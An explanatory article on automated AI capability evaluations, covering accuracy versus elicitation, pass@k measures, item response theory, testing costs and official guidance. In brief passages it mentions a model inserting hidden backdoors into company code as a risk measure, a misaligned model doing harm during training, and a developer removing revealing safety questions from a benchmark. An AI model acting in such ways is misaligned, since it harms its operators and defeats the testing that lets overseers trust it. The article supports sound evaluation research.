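# Accuracy and elicitation limits of automated AI capability evaluations

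## What automated capability evaluations are and why their limits matter

An automated capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, scored without a person judging each answer. An evaluator gives the model a set of questions or tasks, a program or a second model marks each answer, and the marks are combined into a score. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method, and each question or task is called an item. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of government bodies, also defines automated evaluation by scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". Most of the models tested are large language models, which read and write text in small pieces called tokens.

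Developers run these tests on their own models, and so do independent testers and governments. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute's October 2024 account of its first year of testing, says outside testing is useful partly because a tester with no stake in the product can verify the company's claims about it.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) separates a model's capability from its propensity, meaning how prone it is to cause or contribute to harm. A model may be capable of writing a working computer virus but have little propensity to write one for a stranger who asks. The difference affects scoring, because a refusal that counts as a success in a safety test is a missing answer in a capability test.

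### One item from prompt to score

An item in a benchmark on laboratory troubleshooting might ask: "My polymerase chain reaction gives no visible product, although the positive control worked. Name two likely causes and say how I could check each." (The reaction is a standard way of copying DNA.) The item's grading guidance lists five acceptable causes with a check for each. An answer is correct if it gives two of these causes with their checks, and partially correct if it gives one. The wording of the question and the guidance have to match. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, an account of months of such work at the UK institute, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that if the guidance requires two items from a list of five, the question has to ask for two. Otherwise the model loses marks for not meeting a requirement that the question left out.

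The evaluator first wraps the question in a prompt, which may add instructions about length or format and may include a few solved examples (few-shot prompting). A scaffold, the software around the model, then delivers the prompt. For a plain question, the scaffold may only send the text and store the reply. A fuller scaffold gives the model tools, such as a search engine or a way to run code, manages its memory, and lets it take several steps before it answers.

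Each attempt, or run, has a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write between the first prompt and the final answer. Many current models write long intermediate reasoning before they answer, which also counts toward the budget. If the model reaches the limit before it answers, the run ends and usually scores zero, even if the model was close to a solution.

When the model finishes in time, a typical response in the tests that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe is between 100 and 400 words long. Asking the same question again would probably produce a different response, because the model picks its words partly at random. Evaluators can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, but some variation remains even at zero, for instance because of how a provider's computers process requests in batches. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen therefore collect several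 answers to each question, typically five, and average the grades.

The grader in this example is an LLM judge, a language model that marks the answer using the question and the guidance. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's sample prompt presents the answer as a scientist's work and tells the judge to reason step by step before choosing one of four letters: C for correct, P for partially correct, I for incorrect or critically misleading, or N for no answer. The judge must treat the guidance as exhaustive and use no outside knowledge, but it should accept synonyms and longer descriptions with the same meaning. A reluctant answer that offers a "safer" alternative gets an N, as does any answer where it is unclear whether the model refused.

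If the five answers to the laboratory question earn C, C, P, C and I, and the evaluator counts a partial answer as half, the item scores 3.5 out of 5, or 70%. The headline number is the average over all items, and the evaluator has to choose whether to include refusals in it. If a model answers 300 questions once each, with 180 correct answers, 60 wrong answers and 60 refusals, it has answered 60% of all questions correctly and 75% of those it attempted. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen find both figures informative, since a model may decline a question because it lacks tools or information, or because training has taught it to decline.

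### Three formats

In a multiple-choice item, the model picks from a list and a program compares its choice with the answer key. An example is "Which planet has the shortest year? (A) Earth, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars, (D) Venus." Marking is easy and rarely disputed, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the model knew it. Blind guessing scores 25% here on average, and a model that can rule out Earth and Mars has an even chance of guessing correctly. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen rely more on open questions partly for this reason, and partly because people rarely give a chatbot four options to choose from.

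The laboratory question above is an open question, meaning it has many acceptable answers. This format is closer to ordinary use, but it requires a second model to judge the answers. The judge's mistakes affect the score directly, so evaluators compare a sample of its grades with those of human experts.

In an agent task, the model has to do something instead of describing it. The scaffold runs the model in a loop, in which the model issues a command, receives the result and uses it to choose the next command. The UK AI Security Institute makes extensive use of "capture the flag" challenges, a format borrowed from computer-security contests. In a small example, the model gets a command line on an isolated machine and has to find a secret line of text, the flag, in a file that only the administrator may open. It might find that an old backup program on the machine runs with the administrator's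 rights, and use that program to copy the file. A separate program then compares the model's answer with the flag, so no judge has to interpret it. The same format works for easy tasks and for tasks that take many steps.

However, the check covers only the end of the run. A model that completes nine of ten steps scores zero, just like a model that never started. A model also gets the same score for finding the flag in a leftover solution file as it would for breaking into the system.

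Official documents differ on whether to group agent tasks with automated capability evaluations. The UK institute counts them as a subset. The International Network leaves them out of its guide, on the grounds that they raise extra questions about scaffolds, reliability and the isolation of the test machine, but adds that much of its advice also applies to them.

### The three tiers of October 2024

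The main attraction of all three formats is speed. The UK institute had begun testing models before release, when time is short, and in October 2024 it described a pilot scheme that matched testing effort to the level of concern. Under the scheme, testers run quick tests first and slower ones if the results are concerning or surprising.

| Tier | What it involves | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days to run; one to two weeks in all with quality checks and reporting |
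| 2. Standard | Manual work to draw out the particular model's abilities, new attack strategies, a close look at individual successes and failures, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| 3. Elevated | Full expert red-teaming and, in some cases, studies of human users | Several weeks |

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. They cover fewer areas than an automated test and usually try each scenario only once. Uplift studies compare how well people perform a task using the model with how well they perform it using existing tools, such as an internet search.

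The AI Security Institute called the light tier scalable and efficient, but said it had "low accuracy" and gave low confidence that the abilities seen in the test were the most advanced the model had. It concluded that nobody should make strong claims based on automated testing alone, because the tests do not mirror real use, better elicitation might raise the scores, and graders make errors.

The institute, an experienced evaluator, made this assessment in 2024. It put no number on either drawback and described the tiers as a work in progress. Models and testing methods have changed a great deal since then, so the assessment is no substitute for measuring a particular test today. The drawbacks still matter because of how the tiers work. If a score at the light tier is too high, experts spend some weeks investigating an ability the model doesn't have, whereas a score that is too low may mean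 that nobody investigates at all. The institute listed false negatives in the lower tiers among its open scientific questions.

Outside such a scheme, the harm can come from overestimating a model's ability instead. A hospital that buys a model because of an inflated score finds out that the model lacks the ability only after using it with patients.

### Accuracy and elicitation

The two drawbacks the institute identifies are separate problems with separate remedies. Accuracy is whether the score is right for the conditions tested, such as the prompt, scaffold and token budget, while elicitation is whether those conditions brought out what the model can do.

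An invented example shows how much the two can differ. An evaluator gives a model 2,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers, allows 4,000 tokens for each and provides no tools. The model solves 620 of them, or 31%. A program marks the answers, and a hand check of 200 marks finds no mistakes. The usual calculation of chance variation gives a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 33%. This is much narrower than the interval in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the site of Canada's industry department, where a score of 83 on 100 questions has an interval of 74% to 89%.

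The evaluator then reads the transcripts and finds that 900 of the 1,380 failures stopped at the token limit in the middle of a calculation. A colleague repeats the test with 40,000 tokens for each problem and lets the model run short programs. The model then solves 1,480 problems, or 74%. Both scores are accurate. The difference of 43 percentage points is the first test's elicitation gap, which is how far its score falls below the score with better elicitation. Testing 20,000 problems under the old conditions would not have exposed this gap, only narrowed the interval to about 0.6 points either side of a figure still close to 31%.

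The second test does not establish a ceiling either, since another scaffold might reach 80%. An evaluator can prove that a score was too low by beating it, but failing to beat it is much weaker evidence that the model can do no better, because the next technique might succeed. The AI Security Institute conceded in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to match what a well-motivated user could get out of a model.

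Accuracy can also fail on its own. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 100 of the problems that the model solved in the second test. The recorded score drops from 74% to 69%, and a larger budget won't restore it. A lenient LLM judge would instead inflate the score. The two kinds of error can also cancel out. If a lenient grader adds ten points and a tight budget removes ten, the result looks correct, but the same setup will give misleading results for a different model.

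The International Network's advice on comparing models makes a related distinction between generating outputs and evaluating them. Scoring criteria and graders should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to learn what each model is capable of, because results from a poorly suited prompt are weak evidence of what the model could do with a better one. In the laboratory example, the prompt, scaffold and token budget are part of generation, where most elicitation failures arise. The guidance, judge and averaging are part of evaluation, where errors make the score inaccurate.

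A few problems are hard to classify as failures of either accuracy or elicitation. A model may refuse a question it could answer, which is a failure of elicitation, or the judge may mistake a cautious but complete answer for a refusal, which is a failure of accuracy. The two look identical in the average score. Work on elicitation can also make a score inaccurate. An evaluator who adjusts prompts on the same items that produce the final score will partly fit the prompts to those items, and the score will overstate how well the model does on new ones. In the extreme case, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen remark, anyone can reach 100% by putting the correct answer in the prompt. They use one set of questions to choose their techniques and another to report the result.

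### How official guidance now describes these tests

In the United States, the main official text on automated benchmark evaluations is a draft, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its announcement of 30 January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST described the practices as preliminary and voluntary and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers language models and agent systems. It is mainly for the technical staff who run tests, and has three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST described automated benchmarks as a common instrument that may be particularly useful when time, expertise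 or resources are short, but acknowledged that they cannot meet every objective. It also asked for comments on when such tests are more or less useful than other kinds.

The draft does not appear to have been finalized. The international guide still cited it as an initial public draft in July 2026, and NIST's list of the center's news in early December showed no final version. On 24 November, NIST also opened for comment a draft on uplift studies, one of the slower methods (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026; "SI" stands for super intelligence).

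The international guide builds on the NIST draft and addresses third-party evaluators who run existing benchmarks. Network members met in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a first list of agreed practices and open questions in February. The full guide followed in July, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported from a meeting in Seoul.

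The International Network assigns automated tests much the same role as the UK institute's light tier. It recommends them as a complement to manual methods, mainly as "a baseline or screening tool" with periodic human review. It also warns, as the 2024 scheme did not, that evaluators who decide to automate marking tend to drift toward abilities that a machine can mark easily, and may end up measuring a convenient proxy for what they wanted to know. The Network therefore asks evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate when they design a test.

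The guide warns that default settings can hide abilities the model has, and that too much tuning on the test items can overstate them. It defines elicitation as bringing out the model's abilities to the level relevant to what the test is meant to measure. For some tests, that level is the most an expert could extract, and for others it is what a typical user would see.

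## Choosing the claim the score must support

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model fixed 70 of 100 software bugs. A company considering buying the model, a company planning to let it change code without review, and a government worried about criminals using it may all read that score, but each needs it to support a different claim. Evaluators do best to choose the claim before they choose the items, the prompt or the number of attempts, because a test that suits one of these readers can be nearly useless to another.

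| Claim | Example | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical performance | An ordinary user who asks once gets a working fix about 70% of the time. | Buyers, and economists estimating how much work AI can take over |
| Best achievable performance | With good prompts, tools and several attempts, the model can fix at least 90 of these bugs. | Researchers who can check results cheaply, and officials judging what a skilled attacker could do |
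| Consistent performance | The model fixes this kind of bug every time. | Anyone who will use the results without review |
| Rule-out | No user of this product can get the model to exploit these bugs. | Developers and regulators deciding whether a release needs extra safeguards |

An average score can support a claim about typical performance, but not one about consistent performance. Princeton University researchers point out in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that an agent with a 70% success rate on a task does not reliably succeed at it, since any given attempt may fail. They suggest that 90% may be enough where a person works alongside the model but too low where the model works alone. They also tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that accuracy rose steadily across releases between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only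 marginally. Their reliability measure combined consistency, robustness to changes such as rewording, and how well a model could predict its own failures.

A claim about best achievable performance puts a lower bound on the most a model can do, while a rule-out claim puts an upper bound on it. Getting the model to fix 90 bugs is enough to support the first, but a rule-out claim needs an argument about all the methods nobody tried. Testing before release also fails to bound a model's capabilities if the model can get better at a task through repeated attempts, as Epoch AI points out in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). Epoch AI looks for such improvement by having models play a long board game repeatedly, and as of August 2026 it had seen little if any.

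### What successes and failures prove

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task at least sometimes, but a failure shows only that the model failed under the conditions of that run. A wrong answer may come from an unlucky sample of the model's output, an ambiguous question or a fault in the program that reads the answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore diagnoses weaknesses only from groups of similar items, not from a single failed item.

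Many failures are better evidence than one that a model can't solve a problem, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try. An evaluator who tries ten times has a 90% chance of seeing only failures, and may conclude that the model can't solve it. A user who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting a solution. More tries would have corrected this mistake, but not one caused by a poor prompt or a small token budget.

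In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 mathematics problems it had given an unreleased model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Most used computing equivalent, on average, to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

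The average is low, at about 9%, even counting partial progress as success. The ceiling is very high, because these problems were unsolved. The run doesn't show that the other 3,600 or so are beyond the model. It might solve some on a second attempt, with more compute, or with a hint from a mathematician, and some may have no solution as stated. The average also depends on OpenAI's choice of problems, since an easier list would have raised it without any change in the model.

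But the successes have to be genuine. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after posting them. The conclusion about the ceiling clearly holds without those three, but it depends on somebody checking the proofs.

OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems on which the main result had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said each cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. The ten results support a claim about the best the model can do, but not about how often it finds a solution or what a solution costs on average. If OpenAI had spent $2,000 on each of 100 problems to get these ten, the average cost per solution would have been $20,000.

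### One success in several tries, or success every time

Evaluators use three measures to keep these claims apart. If a model solves an item with probability *p* on each try, then:

- pass@1 is the chance of success on one try, which is *p*.
- pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.
- pass^k is the chance of success on all *k* tries, which is *p*^*k*.

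The formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume that the tries are independent, meaning that failing one does not change the chance of failing the next.

A model with a 20% chance of success per try has a 0.8^10, or about 11%, chance of failing all ten tries, so its pass@10 is 89%. A model with a 97% chance per try has a 0.97^4 chance of succeeding on all four of four tries, which is also 89%. The same score can describe a model that usually fails or one that rarely does, so it means almost nothing unless the report states which measure was used.

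Pass@k is a good measure of best achievable performance when someone can tell which attempt succeeded. An attacker knows which of ten attempts broke into the machine, and a proof checker can identify the one valid proof among ten. A patient who gets ten different diagnoses from a chatbot has no such check, so pass@10 overstates the model's usefulness to that patient.

The formulas apply to individual items, and putting a benchmark's average into them can give badly wrong results. Suppose two models both score 50% on 100 items. Model A always solves the same 50 and fails the rest, while Model B has an even chance on every item. Over four tries at each item, Model A solves 50 items at least once and the same 50 every time. Model B solves about 94 at least once and only about six every time. Evaluators therefore have to run each item several times and calculate these measures for each item before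 averaging. The Princeton researchers observe that the difference also matters in use, because a company can work around failures on a fixed set of tasks but not failures that occur on different tasks each time.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of consistency on questions that most people find easy. In one, the model looks at a picture and counts the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, it lists the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The Google researchers began with widely shared social-media posts of leading models making elementary mistakes. They sorted the mistakes by skill and wrote new questions to test one skill at a time. The benchmark, published in November 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related prompts each.

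Of the 18 models tested, the top five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one correct answer among a family's four variants was enough. When all four had to be correct, they averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). On average, a top model therefore got at least one variant wrong in the equivalent of 19 families.

Scattered mistakes are enough to explain a drop of roughly this size. If tries are independent, a model that is right 96% of the time has an 85% chance of getting four out of four right, and a model that is right 98% of the time has a 92% chance. An error rate that looks negligible on single questions therefore matters in practice when a job needs several right answers in a row. Weaker models were much less consistent. In the worst case, the gap between succeeding at least once in four tries and succeeding all four times was 80 percentage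 points.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for weak spots, so the 85.8% doesn't estimate how consistent the models are on easy questions in general. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that a failure look absurd for such a capable model. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. The benchmark also leaves out tool use and multi-step tasks, so consistency in agent work needs a separate test.

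### What it means to have a capability

Two evaluators can agree on every score and still disagree about whether the model "has" the capability. One way to settle this is to set thresholds for the chance of success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a task as within a model's capability if the model's chance of solving it with a given computing budget reaches a chosen level, and as out of reach if that chance is practically zero. The model sometimes solves tasks that fall between these thresholds, but a success may be a lucky guess. With a threshold of 50%, for instance, a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries falls in this middle region, because the model can solve it but can't be relied on to do so.

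In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin draw on philosophical work about human abilities to argue that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". A model counts as trying to add if addition best explains its output, so they don't need to assume that it has intentions. They propose testing this by checking that the answer changes when the numbers do but not when only the wording does. A model instructed to always output 57 will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but it will also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so it isn't adding.

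This condition accounts for memorized answers, which fail on unseen questions, and for refusals, where the model hasn't tried to answer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, adopt much the same definition of capability. They expect propensity to matter more as models become capable of a wider range of dangerous actions.

Under Harding and Sharadin's full definition, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds when it tries under some set of conditions, including the prompt, sampling settings and scaffold. Their procedure is to run many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs where the model wasn't trying, and look for a set with reliable success. If no such set exists, they conclude that the model lacks the capability, though an evaluator can try only a few of the possible sets. They also warn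 against drawing conclusions when the model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how particular models will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment, so that higher scores can be ruled out. The measure might be the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluator chooses the measure, builds a similar test task, draws out the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates to the deployment. Taken literally, this definition would exclude most published benchmark scores, because they are averages rather than upper bounds.

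One condition of the bound is that the testers can get at least as much out of the model as the people they stand in for. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, who would probably be fewer and less skilled.

### A model that needs an expert's prompt

The two definitions lead to different kinds of answer about a model that succeeds only with expert help. Suppose a model breaks into 2 of 100 test machines when a beginner asks it to in plain words. A specialist then spends two days writing instructions on how to examine a machine for weaknesses, and the model breaks into 70 when given these instructions.

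On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model has the capability if 70% counts as reliable. The beginner's prompt affected its performance but not its competence. They would give each model whatever prompt suits it best, however peculiar, as long as the prompt doesn't supply the answer. If the specialist's instructions name the weakness in each machine, the model is only following directions. The evaluator can check by using the same instructions on new machines with different weaknesses and seeing whether the model changes its method and still gets in.

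Harding and Sharadin also distinguish a model's general ability from its ability in one deployment. If a bank's customers can only choose from a fixed menu of questions, they can't give the model the specialist's instructions, so it lacks the ability in that setting.

Redwood Research's definition gives a separate number for each deployment. For a service open to the public, the bound can't be lower than 70, because specialists can sign up. It may need to be higher, since another specialist might do better with two weeks to work on the prompt. For a service that only beginners use, a bound near 2 might hold until somebody posts the instructions online. To account for such changes, Redwood Research proposes repeating the evaluation as prompting and other methods improve.

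The right figure to report depends on the reader. An employer whose staff are all beginners needs the 2%, and a regulator needs the 70%, labeled as a lower limit on what the model can do. Neither figure is much use to a security firm that wants to run the model unattended on its clients' machines, because we can't tell from one attempt per machine whether the model would break into the same 70 machines every time or has a 70% chance of breaking into each of the 100.

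## Planning the speed, scale and cost of a test

Repeated attempts would answer the security firm's question, but every attempt takes time and costs money. Testers told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now sometimes get days with a new model before its release instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. An evaluator therefore has to work out in advance how many items to run, how many times to run each, and what that will cost.

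### What automation makes possible

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) put 109,564 questions to each of 65 models. The questions came from 27 benchmarks and covered subjects such as organic chemistry, medicine, finance and programming. Marking the 7.1 million answers at 30 seconds each would take one person about 30 years of full-time work.

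A program also applies the same rule to every answer from every model. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built shared software for testing agents and ran it 21,730 times, with nine models on nine benchmarks. They cut the time from weeks to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each.

An evaluator who has stored the scores of last year's models can compare a new model with them by running only the new model, provided the conditions match. If the evaluator has also stored the models' answers and somebody finds a mistake in the answer key, the evaluator can mark those answers again without paying for new ones.

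Developers also test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of Pythia, a family of 16 research models with 154 checkpoints each, so testing every checkpoint once means testing 2,464 models. For small models, this can cost more than the training did. In a post on X that Axios quoted, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a testing organization, gave a safety reason for testing this early. He argued that a smart, misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests, before its public release. Automated tests can keep up with a series of checkpoints, which is not possible for experts who need weeks for each model.

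### What a full run costs

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected the fees for 242 agent runs on Kapoor and Stroebl's leaderboard. A run is one agent's pass through a whole benchmark. The table adds two benchmarks that require many hours of research work from the agent.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Median cost | Highest cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 customer-service tasks | $22 | $180 | Ndzomga |
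| GAIA | 165 general-assistant tasks | $140 | $2,829 | Ndzomga |
| SWE-bench Verified (short version) | 50 software repairs | $163 | $1,600 | Ndzomga |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $276 | $1,610 | Ndzomga |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each | about $5,500 (one estimate) | – | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers, 12 hours each | about $9,500 (one estimate) | – | Hugging Face |

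Costs vary within a benchmark because of the model's price and the scaffold. A single software repair cost between $0.08 and $32. Paying more doesn't reliably buy a better score. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold scored 40% for $1,577, and another scored 42% for $171. All these figures are for a single pass. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times, to see how consistent the agents are, would raise the total cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

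Grading can cost more than the attempts. Running OpenAI's o1 model on the 20 papers in PaperBench cost about $8,000. Based on Hugging Face's figures, grading the results with o1 would cost about $16,600. A smaller model could grade them for $1,320.

Writing the items adds to the cost. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder security benchmark built on unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw sells for $50,000 to $100,000, so 50 would cost at least $2.5 million.

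Most of the models in the table date from 2025. For newer ones, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates a cost per task by dividing the total cost of its main set of tests by the number of tasks. On a recent version of that set, it reported $0.51 per task for the cheapest setting of Claude Sonnet 5 and $0.82 for the cheapest setting of GPT-6 Astra. The range across models is much wider. Willison described a chart from the firm on which DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about $0.028 per task and the models that beat it cost between $0.40 and $3. At those rates, a test of 1,000 similar tasks could cost from about $28 to $3,000, depending on the model.

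List prices are a poor guide to how much testing costs will differ between models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both had list prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and they tied on Artificial Analysis's index. But the firm found that GPT-6 Astra cost only about 40% as much per task. Most of that gap must come from how many tokens each model used. An evaluator can check token use cheaply by running ten or twenty items first.

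### How agent tasks change the arithmetic

A test that asks 100 questions once each, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per answer, uses at most 6.4 million tokens. A test that runs 100 agent tasks five times each, with a limit of 10 million tokens per run, may use up to 5 billion, about 780 times as many.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If the model wrote every token, the questions would cost $256 and the agent tasks $200,000. These are upper limits, since many runs finish early.

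The bill for the agent tasks should be much lower, because an agent uses most of its tokens to reread its own history. Suppose it takes 100 steps, and each step adds 1,000 tokens that the model writes and 1,000 that the computer returns. The model has 2,000 tokens of history to read at the second step and 198,000 at the hundredth. Over the whole run it processes about 10 million tokens, of which only 200,000 are new.

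Providers charge less for text that the model has recently read and they have cached. For Claude Fable 5.2, the cached price is $0.20 per million tokens. Rereading then costs about $2 per run and new text just under $5, so 500 runs cost about $3,400, plus a small charge for storing the text. Without the cache, they would cost about $42,000. The number of tokens alone is therefore a poor guide to the cost in dollars, and an evaluator should check that her scaffold uses the cache before she starts the runs.

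Tests made up of plain questions can get a different discount, for batch processing. Anthropic halved its prices for batch processing of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and other providers offer similar discounts for work that can wait. Agents can rarely use these discounts, because an agent needs each reply before taking its next step.

Runs can take place in parallel, so adding more raises the cost but not necessarily the time. At the 52 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting, a 64,000-token answer takes about 20 minutes, and 100 answers in parallel take the same time. The agent in the example would spend about half an hour writing, plus the time its commands take to run. Usage limits can remove this advantage. If the provider allows a million tokens a minute and counts the tokens the agent rereads, the 100 answers would take less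 than seven minutes under that limit, but the agent runs' 5 billion tokens would take three and a half days.

### Finding the items that tell most

The obvious way to save money is to run fewer items. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the full score, only a less precise one. Item response theory, a set of methods from human testing, tries to do better by picking the items that reveal most about a particular model. A common version has this formula:

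P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that the model answers the item correctly, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. When θ equals b, P is 50%. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises as θ passes b. Evaluators estimate these values from the past answers of many models. Roughly, an item that few models get right has a high b, and an item that strong models get right and weak ones get wrong has a high a.

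The formula also gives the information in an answer, meaning how much it narrows the estimate of θ. This is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when P is 50%. With a = 1.5, it falls quickly as the item becomes too easy:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.02 |

Items that are too hard lose information at the same rate. In both cases the evaluator could have guessed the result, so it teaches her little. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is at best one divided by the square root of the total. Sixteen well-matched items give a total of 9 and a standard error of a third of a unit. If all the items are two units too easy, she needs 89 for the same precision.

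That sum assumes the items are independent once ability is taken into account. Real items overlap, as the LessWrong forum post *Enough is enough* points out, so each additional item adds less than the formula predicts.

A whole benchmark can also be badly matched to the models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor, which would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

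Adaptive testing uses the formula to choose each item in turn. The program starts with an item of medium difficulty, updates its estimate of θ after each answer, and then picks the item with the most information at the new estimate. A model that keeps answering correctly therefore gets harder questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applied this to language models. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the method used one-fiftieth as many items as standard methods. *Fluid Benchmarking*, from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, reports that the method's scores also varied less and predicted results on other tests better.

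A fixed short test is simpler to run. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that Kipnis and colleagues cut six benchmarks to less than 3% of their combined 28,632 items.

### Taking the price of each item into account

A test with fewer items is not always cheaper to run, because some items cost much more than others. When Krumdick and colleagues ran GPT-4o, a typical question about faulty data tables cost 60 times as much as one about world religions. They therefore chose the items with the most information per token, based on the number of tokens that earlier models had used on each item.

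Their version of item response theory gives each model several abilities, one of which affects every item. To test it, they fitted the item values on 55 models and treated the other ten as new, repeating this with 20 different splits. The program chose questions for each new model one at a time and used the answers to predict the model's scores on 112 tasks for which it had none of that model's answers.

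After 16 questions, the predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average, and after 128 questions by less than 6. Choosing questions by information alone took about 141,000 tokens to bring the average error below 7 points, while choosing them by information per token took 22,000, about 85% fewer. Picking the questions that used the fewest tokens did much worse, because many of them provided almost no information.

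An average error of 7 points is small enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but too large to rank two models that score 71% and 74%. The study's main analysis excluded reasoning models, which most evaluators now test. A small check on 16 tasks with one reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no clear loss of accuracy.

### Choosing by what the questions measure

Even a cheap test can waste money if half its questions measure something other than what the test is meant to measure. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, checks for this by estimating several abilities at once from the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions. Six of the 16 benchmarks were about reasoning and ten about safety, but the researchers did not give the program these labels. It found two main abilities, which matched general reasoning and safety, and found them again each time the researchers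 repeated the analysis.

Some benchmarks gave unexpected results. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, were much more closely related to reasoning than to safety. A model can fail one BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi, by losing track of who did what. An evaluator who wants to measure bias could use such results to drop the questions that mostly test reading.

Ai2 also reports that a plain average score ranks models slightly better than BenchMIRT when the aim is to predict results on random unseen questions. BenchMIRT is more useful for understanding a benchmark than for replacing its score. A developer could also misuse it to find the most revealing safety questions and remove them.

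Adaptive tests also seem to work for safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that one study recovered full rankings of models at over 80% lower cost. But *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) warns that safety benchmarks cover different kinds of harm and share no single underlying ability, so a result on one may not predict a result on another.

### Choosing which topics to test

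Item response theory needs questions that other models have already answered, and a new subject may have none. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, had a language model write the test and used active learning, in which a program chooses what to measure next, to decide which topics were worth the cost of testing.

OpenAI's o4-mini divided mathematics into ten areas and 78 narrower capabilities, such as solving linear equations. It also wrote, solved and checked 8,529 problems, about 109 per capability. A second program used each capability's description to place it on a two-dimensional map, with similar topics close together.

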